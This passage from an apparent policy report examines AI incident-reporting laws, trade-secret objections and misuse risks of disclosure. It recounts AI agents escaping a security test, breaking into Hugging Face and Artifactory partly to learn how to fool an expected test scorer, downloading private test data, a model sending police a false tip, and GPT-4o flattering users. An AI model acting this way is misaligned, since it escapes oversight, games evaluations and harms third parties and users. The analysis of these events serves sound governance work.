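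The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). A day later, Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, cited the visa applications as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

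The administration has also relied on an accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a voluntary promise to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), the companies agreed in early December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have an independent oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027.

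If Michael's system becomes a formal federal standard, it could replace part of California's. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if its reporting standards are about as strict as the state's or stricter. Developers would then need to follow only one set of rules, but California might no longer receive the reports directly.

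### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several reporting laws. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, is the most relevant to unpredicted failures because it would often require reports even when no harm has occurred. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers of the most advanced models would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous activity, including a model trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

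The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced on 23 July, would set national rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties in these areas, which could have blocked California's plan to widen SB 53. On 19 November, the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a new version that would not override stronger state laws. The full text of that version wasn't available at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

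Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says the bill would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would also have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. This second route is useful because an evaluator may have less reason than the developer to hope that a problem will go away, but it covers only risks on a list. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting.

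A narrower Senate bill would use the government's power as a customer to make the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill concentrates on spying, theft and sabotage, so it is more about protecting models than about preventing the harm they could cause.

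None of these proposals had become law by early December. Saxena (2026) found in September that none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* had reached a vote of the full House. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support for rules on frontier models as bipartisan, but the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain.

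The White House has also opposed at least one state reporting bill. In February 2026, it called a Utah bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which failed, would have required large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Eight months later, the White House itself demanded that companies report incidents immediately. The Utah bill's Republican sponsor plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

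Britain has a similar gap. In its November report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed mandatory incident reporting among the powers missing from UK law.

### Failures that the definitions leave out

Legislators can define a reportable incident by the harm it causes or by what the AI system does. A definition based on harm can cover any cause, but it lets developers wait to report until somebody gets hurt. A definition based on behaviour can produce a report much earlier, but only if legislators anticipated that behaviour.

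Applying some of these definitions to events from earlier in the story shows the difference. The answers below are based on the plain wording, which a court or regulator might read differently.

| Event | California and New York | OpenAI's proposed wording | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission, May and June 2026 | No | Doubtful | Probably |
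| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | No, according to California | Yes | Probably |
| Claude sends the police a false tip, July 2026 | No | No | Doubtful |
| GPT-4o flatters users and encourages them to act on impulse, April 2025 | No | No | No |

Moran introduced his bill before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the break-in, but the bill would probably have covered it. This is some evidence that a list of behaviours can cover events its author didn't know about. But researchers had warned for years that AI systems might evade human oversight, so the danger wasn't hard to foresee. OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk of flattery, yet none of these definitions would have required a report about GPT-4o.

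The laws can also miss a failure because of who developed the model. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open models and AI agents also urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. The models could run on local machines, where the original developer might never see what they did. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

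California's plan to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" would probably cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Whether it would cover Claude's false tip to the police is less clear, because Anthropic could argue that it had given the model poor instructions rather than lost control of it.

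## Does disclosure harm the companies that disclose?

AI developers can spend months and millions of dollars finding out which data and training methods work best. If they publish what they learn, competitors can skip the failed experiments. A competitor in a country without disclosure laws can read what everyone else publishes and reveal nothing itself. Lawyers and journalists can also quote candid reports of failures against the company that wrote them, so a company that must report whatever it finds may decide not to look for failures.

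IBM's figures give a rough idea of how much a competitor could save if a developer disclosed its training settings. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that one of its small models cost $10 million. IBM spent $4 million on processing data, $2 million on searching for good training settings, $2 million on the main training run, and $2 million on later training and experiments. A competitor that knew the right settings could have skipped the search and some of the later experiments, saving perhaps 20% to 40% of the total, but it would still have needed the data and the computers. Frontier models cost much more, and their developers don't publish how the spending is divided.

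### What each kind of disclosure gives away

Disclosing training methods gives away the most, because competitors can copy them directly. Evaluation results mostly show what a model does well or badly. Competitors can use that in their advertising, but it doesn't explain how to build a better model. Incident reports usually give away the least. For example, a competitor that reads about agents leaving each other messages learns what to watch for, but not how to train a more capable agent.

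There are exceptions. Full logs may contain a customer's data or reveal an unreleased product, and an explanation of the cause may describe part of the training. But investigators and competitors mostly want different things, as some of the earlier cases show:

| Failure | What investigators needed | What mainly a competitor would want |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Which reward signals OpenAI had changed, how much each counted, and how the model behaved without each change | The rest of the reward system and the training data |
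| The goblin habit | Which reward favoured goblins, and whether those answers went into later training | How OpenAI designs its rewards |
| The Hugging Face break-in | The agents' instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether training had rewarded similar behaviour | How OpenAI made its models good at hacking |
| OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning | The share of training attempts affected, and the total amount of training | The total amount of training |

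To diagnose a failure, investigators mainly need to know what changed between a version that worked and one that didn't. That information is less useful to a competitor than the full training method. OpenAI could explain the goblins without publishing its reward system, and other developers still learned what to check.

The accidental grading of reasoning is a harder case, because Redwood couldn't finish its calculation without a number that OpenAI considered commercially sensitive. OpenAI could have given Redwood the number in confidence, or published a rough range, which might have been enough.

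Secrets also lose value with time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If competitors catch up that quickly without being told how, a developer that described a method a year later would often give away little, though a company may rely on one good method for years. Incident reports have to arrive quickly to be useful, so delaying them would be a bad idea, but they usually contain the fewest secrets.

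Companies clearly value the details of how they train their models, or at least prefer not to disclose them, even when they give the finished models away. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable releases of open models and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI has asked the courts to accept the trade-secret objection. Since January 2026, a California law called AB 2013, which is separate from SB 53, has required developers that offer generative AI to the public to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers twelve topics, including the sources of the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and how the developer cleaned it.

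xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later motion, which Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes, it said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing models like its own. It made three constitutional claims:

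- California was taking its property without compensation, because a trade secret loses its value once it is public.
- California was forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.
- The law was too vague for a company to know what it had to disclose.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI hadn't shown its datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

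The court ruled on xAI's evidence at an early stage, so the company could still win with better evidence. Courts can hear trade secrets in private, so it is a little surprising that xAI wasn't more specific.

The legal research group LawAI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries by then. Both companies have at least as much to lose as xAI, so such a summary probably doesn't reveal much of value. It may not tell the public much either. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face".

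xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. At the hearing on 18 November, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and brought up recent decisions that had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. No ruling had followed by early December.

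The free-speech claim matters most for other AI laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on how strictly the judges examine the law:

| Test | Who supports it | Likely effect on disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | xAI | Nearly any disclosure law could be at risk |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Judge Bernal applied it | Laws can survive, but companies have a better chance of challenging and delaying them |
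| Rational basis | California | Governments have much more freedom to require disclosure |

California argues that the lenient test applies because the summaries help consumers choose between products, which makes them "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). That argument suits a public summary of training data better than a confidential incident report, which no consumer would read. California would probably need to defend incident reports on public safety grounds instead.

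A narrow win for xAI on trade secrets wouldn't much hinder investigations of unpredicted failures. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose which behaviour they rewarded, so its summaries would not have revealed the cause of the flattery or the goblins. A broad win on free speech would be much worse, because it could also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

### Redactions and confidential reports

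Legislators have tried to address the trade-secret objection with exemptions. SB 53 lets a developer remove information from its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information. It must also keep the full version for five years.

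The developer first decides what counts as a trade secret, and nobody has to approve that decision before publication. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce these parts of the law, so a researcher who thinks a company has removed too much can complain but can't sue. After a serious failure, investigators could still use the unredacted version to check what the company knew when it released the model.

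The EU relies more on confidential disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them and give the AI Office the documents on request. Officials may request only what they strictly need for their work, and must protect trade secrets and keep the information secure. The public gets much less information. This arrangement could work well for diagnosing failures if the AI Office's staff know what to ask for. They need that expertise because nobody outside can notice what they miss.

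Companies can also use confidentiality to hide details that would be of little use to a competitor. For example, Tesla at first withheld the fact that remote operators had been driving in some of its robotaxi crashes. A rule could prevent some of this by naming details that a company may never redact, such as the version of the model, what it did and what harm followed.

### What companies withhold by choice

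The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, is the best measure of what AI companies do not disclose. Its 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions each. Thirty-four questions concern how the company built its main model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards. A company gets one point for each question on which it discloses enough.

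Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. They discussed the rest, then let the companies respond. Companies gained almost 10 points on average at this stage, often by clarifying or adding to their disclosures. A low score can therefore partly reflect a lack of effort rather than a firm decision to keep something secret.

The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers made the questions stricter and kept only nine unchanged, so much of the latest fall may come from the new questions. But other signs also point to less openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its model's computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had the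 third-highest score. The 2025 edition still seemed to be the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results.

These were some of the weakest categories in 2025, with the percentage of points that four of the companies earned:

| Category | Average of all 13 | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepSeek | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
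| Size and content of the training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| How people use the model | 25% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 80% |
| Computing power | 26% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| Who uses the model and in which products | 29% | 14% | 29% | 0% | 86% |
| Where the training data came from | 31% | 8% | 25% | 17% | 100% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, revealed more than OpenAI or Anthropic about its computing power and the size of its training data. It was already publishing some of the information that US developers say it would harm them to share, although they may be right that Chinese rivals don't have to do the same. DeepSeek was much less open about risks.

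IBM scored 95 out of 100, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for this information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into a product. These results cast doubt on one company's reason for declining to take part, which was that such openness is inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. However, none of the top three makes the most capable models, so they may have fewer secrets worth copying.

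Companies have reasons for silence besides competition. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over their training data, and Anthropic settled one of these cases for $1.5 billion. A company that lists its sources may help future plaintiffs. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company fears being copied or being sued, but the difference matters for policy. Confidential reporting is a sensible way to protect against copying, but a company that used other people's work illegally has a much weaker claim to secrecy.

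Legal risk may also explain why companies are more willing to publish what their models can do than what risks they pose. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone harmed by the model win a lawsuit.

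### Lawsuits as a reason not to look

A duty to report could discourage a company from searching for failures. In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious hidden flaw. Searching its records would cost $1 million and would certainly find any such flaw. If the flaw exists and the company leaves it alone, there is a 30% chance that it will cost the company $50 million.

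Without a duty to report, the search saves the company an average of $1.5 million (10% × 30% × $50 million), which is more than the $1 million it costs. If the company has to report what it finds, and a report would cost it $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the average saving falls to $500,000 and the company would be better off not searching. Under a duty to report, the search pays for itself only if a report costs less than $5 million.

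Legislators can change this by making reports less harmful to the companies that file them, either by keeping the reports confidential or by limiting how people can use them in court. They can also require companies to search for problems and penalise those that don't. Aviation's limited immunity is an example of the first approach. So is a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which prevents courts from using a company's report as evidence. Victims can still sue over the attack, but they have to prove their case from other records.

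That seems a better model for AI than complete immunity, because people harmed by a company should still be able to get compensation. SB 53 doesn't offer this protection. It keeps incident reports out of public records, but a victim could still sue under other laws and demand the company's documents.

The 2026 break-ins show that companies have the most reason to stay silent when nobody else has noticed the problem. OpenAI had little to gain by hiding its role in the Hugging Face attack, since Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server and told law enforcement. Anthropic could probably have kept its own break-ins secret, because the two victims it reached hadn't noticed them. It still searched for them and published what it found, so legal risk doesn't always stop a company from searching. But this comparison would miss any company that never searched, or that searched and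 stayed silent.

The harm from disclosing a failure is also easy to confuse with the harm from the failure itself. OpenAI said that stronger security for its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), but it would have needed better security even if nobody had found out about the break-in. The California attorney general's lawsuit is closer to a harm from disclosure, though the state might well have sued anyway once Hugging Face identified the attacker.

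### Do the rules protect large companies?

Some critics worry instead that large developers want these rules because smaller competitors will struggle to follow them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports one expert's view that OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53 may help the company keep its lead. In the same article, Darren Kimura, a chief executive, says competitors may lack the resources to absorb the extra costs.

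A fixed compliance cost is a bigger burden for a small company. If compliance costs $1 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue spends 2% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million spends 0.2%.

Legislators have used thresholds to exempt smaller companies from some requirements. In California, frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue do not have to publish a safety framework or send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must still report incidents, but few small companies train models above the 10^26-operation threshold that makes a company a frontier developer. AI21 Labs, for example, reported using 6 × 10^23 operations to train its 2024 model, less than 1% of that threshold.

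AB 2013 has no revenue threshold, so the worry that disclosure will harm small companies is more reasonable there. But revenue thresholds exempt small developers, who can also produce models that fail in new and dangerous ways.

The burden of disclosure depends as much on the type of duty as on the threshold. The US car regulator estimated that each crash report or update would take two hours, which suggests that filling in an incident report takes little work. The monitoring and stronger security that OpenAI wants the law to require could prevent much more harm than reporting, but they need engineers and computing power, so they are the part of its proposal most likely to burden smaller rivals.

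Disclosure rules could help smaller companies. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, supports AB 2013 and calls transparency a prerequisite for competition. A startup that builds on another company's model can choose better if it knows how each model was tested, and it can learn from failures that it lacks the resources to find itself. Wan and colleagues found that smaller developers were more willing to describe how they built their models, while the largest ones did better on written policies. A rule about training data might therefore burden large companies more than small ones, while the reverse might be true of a rule that demands long policy documents.

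### Has anyone measured the harm?

Nobody seems to have measured how much business an AI developer has lost because of a mandatory disclosure. Wan and colleagues list the costs of transparency as an open question. xAI's failure to give the court a specific example is weak evidence that a high-level summary does little harm, but we can infer little from it about a rule that required the details of a training method.

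Companies also lose secrets, or fear they do, without any disclosure law. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. To estimate the harm from a disclosure rule, researchers would have to exclude the effects of what competitors already learn by hiring each other's staff, reading published research and studying each other's products.

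Some evidence of harm comes from a different kind of disclosure. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019), by the economists Matthias Breuer, Christian Leuz and Steven Vanhaverbeke, examines European rules that make companies above a certain size publish their accounts. It found that the rules discouraged innovation and that the remaining innovation became more concentrated in a few large companies. This supports the fears that disclosure enables copying and helps the biggest firms.

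Publishing an incident report should harm a company less than publishing its accounts, though, because accounts show competitors which products are profitable, while an incident report mostly shows what went wrong. In theory, researchers could make a similar comparison between AI developers just above and just below California's revenue threshold, but too few companies train frontier models for the result to mean much.

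## Can disclosed information be misused?

Attackers, as well as competitors, might exploit a candid report. If a developer explains how somebody got past its model's safeguards, attackers can try the same method on that model or on others. Criminals can use evaluation results to find the model that is best at breaking into computers. Anything published online may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then memorise the answers to a safety test or learn the behaviour that a report describes.

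Publication can prevent misuse as well as encourage it, because defenders read the same reports as attackers. Which effect is stronger depends a lot on whether anyone can fix the problem and how quickly the fix reaches the people who need it.

### Who gains from publication?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics used arguments from the same field, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

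Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that the usual practice for software flaws might not suit AI. Their framework comes down to a few questions about any risky publication:

- Would attackers have got the information anyway?
- Do they have the skills and resources to use it?
- Did defenders already know, and will publication get more of them to work on a solution?
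- Does a good solution exist, and how easily can it spread?

Disclosed information most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone".

Disclosure is easier to justify for ordinary software flaws, because the maker can often write a patch (an update that removes the flaw) within weeks and send it out over the internet, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. Disclosing a flaw in locks is riskier because it is harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

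Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be more like the locks, because people often misuse it to deceive others. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no update can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in "a significant fraction of cases". Their argument was theoretical, and they didn't try to measure the fraction.

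The argument applies less well to incident reports, because it is mainly about research that gives people a new ability, and an incident report usually describes a defect. In an appendix on accidental harm, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a key remedy for a defect is to fix the technology itself. Companies that run their models on their own servers can often do this for all users at once. For example, OpenAI began to undo GPT-4o's flattery within four days of releasing the update that caused it.

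Open-weight models are harder to fix because an attacker can keep using the old version after the developer releases a corrected one. Jailbreaks written for one model also often work on others, so a developer that fixed its own model and then published the jailbreak could endanger its competitors' users.

These are rough answers to the framework's questions for some of the things a developer might disclose:

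| What the developer discloses | Could attackers find it anyway? | Can anyone fix it? | Would the fix spread quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in ordinary software | Often | Usually | Yes, if the maker runs the software; otherwise customers have to install it |
| A jailbreak for a model on the developer's servers | Often | Partly | Yes for that model, but not for competitors' models |
| A jailbreak for an open-weight model | Often | Only in new versions | No |
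| A habit such as flattery | Easily | Usually | Yes, if the developer runs the model |
| A test result showing that a model is good at hacking | Often, by trying it | The developer can restrict access | Yes, unless people have already downloaded the model |

By this reasoning, developers have little excuse for hiding faults like flattery, which harm ordinary users and are of almost no use to attackers. The case for publishing test results is less clear, but most developers already publish capability scores to attract customers, so a criminal doesn't need a safety report to choose a model.

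### What happened after people disclosed software flaws

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, found that disclosing flaws in software made companies release patches sooner. The companies may have done so partly to avoid losing money. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, cites a study in which software companies lost market value after people disclosed flaws in their products.

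The blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016) later reanalysed the patch data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, companies patched flaws sooner if people had reported them privately, perhaps because private reports tended to concern the most dangerous flaws. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that private reporting made patches take 35% longer, or 63% longer in a revised model.

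That conclusion seems to be the reverse of what the results show. The model estimates how likely a patch is to arrive at any given time, and in the published output that likelihood is higher on average for private reports. The model also fits the data poorly, so it isn't strong evidence either way. The claim that publicity speeds up patches therefore still depends on the original study.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang tested whether publicity also attracts attackers by using 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no real users, so almost any traffic to them is suspicious. They counted attacks that used any of 328 known flaws during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They then compared attacks on flaws that were still secret, public flaws without a patch, and public flaws with a patch available.

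Their simplest comparison suggests that publishing a flaw adds 0.74 attacks per computer per day and that patching a public flaw removes 0.48. However, the table behind these figures appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on public, unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the table treats this as a rise. Correcting the sign makes a big difference:

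| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw (attacks per computer per day) | Effect of patching a public flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Simple comparison, with the sign corrected | +0.25 | About 0 |
| Regression that compares each flaw with itself over time | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The results from all three methods suggest that publishing a flaw leads to somewhat more attacks, but they differ on whether a patch reduces attacks. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few popular ones may have determined the results. Honeypots also can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

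A patch can itself help attackers, because they can study it to learn what it fixes. Arora and colleagues found that the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if a patch was available, compared with 40 days if none was.

The best evidence on attacks comes from a much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham. They used 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 companies. The alerts dated from 2006 and 2007, according to a class summary from Temple University. They compared flaws announced publicly right away with flaws first reported privately.

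Publishing flaws immediately brought attacks sooner and spread them to more companies, but the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. On the London School of Economics business blog, Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that defenders responded faster too, so attackers gave up and moved on to other flaws. They don't conclude that private reporting is always better.

Both studies of attacks counted attempts, which can rise while successful attacks fall. Arora and colleagues model the expected number of successful attacks as the number of attempts multiplied by the share of computers that are still vulnerable. Suppose publication raises attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 but also leads so many people to install a patch that the vulnerable share falls from 80% to 20%. Successful attacks would then fall from 800 to 400.

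Publishing working attack code is riskier than announcing that a flaw exists. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, written with the Cyentia Institute, examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When somebody published attack code before a patch existed, attackers got an average head start of 47 days. Kenna sells tools for managing security flaws, so it has an interest in the subject, but the result makes sense. Incident reports almost never need to include such code.

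### What AI changes

Arora's and Mitra's data are about 20 years old, from a time when people had to study each patch and write each attack themselves. AI can now do some of this work, so defenders probably have less than 16 days. AI could also bring more unskilled attackers into the Goldilocks zone by helping them turn a vague report into a working attack.

Attackers with capable AI need published reports less because they can find flaws on their own. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet about 47 hours after the company brought its rebuilt software online in July 2026. They used a previously unknown flaw, so secrecy gave no protection.

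Defenders may also have more flaws to deal with. Mitra and Ransbotham found that immediate publication helped attackers most when people were reporting many flaws at once and security staff were already busy. Those conditions could become constant if AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. AI can also help defenders write patches, but customers still have to install them.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

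Security researchers usually deal with this problem through coordinated disclosure. The details vary, but it generally goes like this:

1. The person who finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately.
2. Both keep the report confidential while the maker confirms the flaw.
3. The maker writes a patch, or at least finds a way to limit the damage.
4. The maker releases the patch and tells customers to install it.
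5. The two sides publish a description at an agreed time, often with a number from a public catalogue so that everyone knows which flaw they mean.

OpenAI promises to follow much the same steps when somebody reports a flaw in its own software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company finds in other companies' software, including those it finds with AI. OpenAI announced the policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), where it predicted that coordinated disclosure would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable.

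OpenAI had to use the policy a year later. On 5 July 2026, its staff discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. The next day, OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog. This was 10 days before Hugging Face told the public about the break-in and 15 days before OpenAI did.

OpenAI's first public statement didn't name Artifactory. JFrog named its product on 27 July in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). By then it had released a fix, protected the customers whose copies it hosted, and told the others to update. *Before the Hugging Face Breach* reports that several Artifactory flaws appeared in the public catalogue the same day. At least three entries credited OpenAI's researchers, though neither company had confirmed that these were the flaws the agents had used. Fortune reported that OpenAI named Artifactory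 the day after JFrog did. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, which gave customers about a month to update first.

Coordinated disclosure seems to have worked well for JFrog's customers, but it didn't protect Hugging Face, because from 8 July the agents used a different flaw from the one OpenAI had reported, and JFrog couldn't repair a flaw it didn't know about. Reporting the first flaw also couldn't stop the agents from looking for other ways out, so OpenAI needed to deal with that too.

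Private reporting can also let a company delay a repair, since nobody outside is pressing for one. Arora and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work which concluded that neither secrecy nor immediate publication is best, and that a publication deadline can push companies to act. A deadline is harder to set for an AI failure, because some failures have no complete fix and others affect many developers' models. A sensible rule might be to warn every affected developer at the start and publish a general warning by a fixed date, but hold back the method for longer if publishing it would mainly help attackers.

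General warnings can be very useful. Anthropic found its own break-ins before anybody had publicly named Artifactory. To find them, it needed to know that another company's agents had escaped from a security test, but not which flaw they had used.

### Spoiled tests

Published test questions may end up in the text that developers collect to train their models. A later model might then get a question right because the answer was in its training data, and its score would be weak evidence of how it behaves in a situation nobody has written about. Developers can try to filter the questions out, but this is hard because people copy and discuss popular tests all over the internet.

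A developer can avoid much of this by publishing what a test measures, how it ran the test and what it found, while showing the questions only to auditors. But other researchers then can't repeat the test. As a compromise, OpenAI released most of the data for its test of how informative a model's reasoning is.

Agents with internet access can look for test material while taking the test. On 26 May 2026, OpenAI's agents asked for access to two restricted test datasets on Hugging Face. On 12 July, during the break-in, they downloaded a private dataset for another security test. Keeping test data off the public web therefore isn't enough to protect it from a model that is good at breaking into computers.

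Even a description of a test can affect the result. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which described the test they were taking, and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how to fool the check they expected. If OpenAI had kept the agents from reading about the test, they might have submitted their answers and stopped. But without a public description, outsiders would have found it much harder to judge what OpenAI's results meant.

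### Can reports teach bad behaviour?

Some people worry that models will learn to misbehave from training on accounts of models that misbehaved. Some indirect evidence supports this. Vetter and colleagues linked emergent misalignment to stories about villains in ordinary training text, and the goblin habit passed from one OpenAI model to the next.

Neither case involved incident reports, though. Vetter and colleagues also didn't show that removing the villain stories would prevent the misbehaviour. A more direct test would be to train two models on text that differs only in whether it includes accounts of misaligned AI, and compare how they behave.

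How a report presents bad behaviour may affect what models learn from it. In the emergent misalignment experiments, training on insecure code didn't make models malicious when the researchers presented the code as teaching material. Similarly, thousands of raw transcripts of an agent cheating may harm a model trained on them more than a report that explains what the agent did wrong. This is only a guess, because the experiments trained a finished model further on a small, concentrated set of examples, while a published report would be a tiny part of a new model's training data.

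Withholding incident reports would probably do little to keep accounts of AI misbehavior out of training data. Journalists and social media users wrote far more about the Hugging Face break-in than OpenAI did, and novelists have written about murderous machines for a century. Developers can exclude the reports from their own training data if they consider the risk serious, and publishers could label the reports to make this easier. Investigators need the raw transcripts, but they can usually read them without anyone publishing thousands of them.

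### Who can be trusted with the details?

The danger of misuse is greatest when a developer immediately publishes an attack method that still works, since attackers learn it at the same time as defenders. People affected by a failure rarely need to know the method. If an agent has stolen someone's data, that person needs to know what it took and which passwords to change, but not how it got in.

Other developers often need more detail to test their own systems. Six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already share some of it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that, under an agreement from March 2025, they exchange information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this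 information only for safety and security purposes. The Forum says the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gives no examples.

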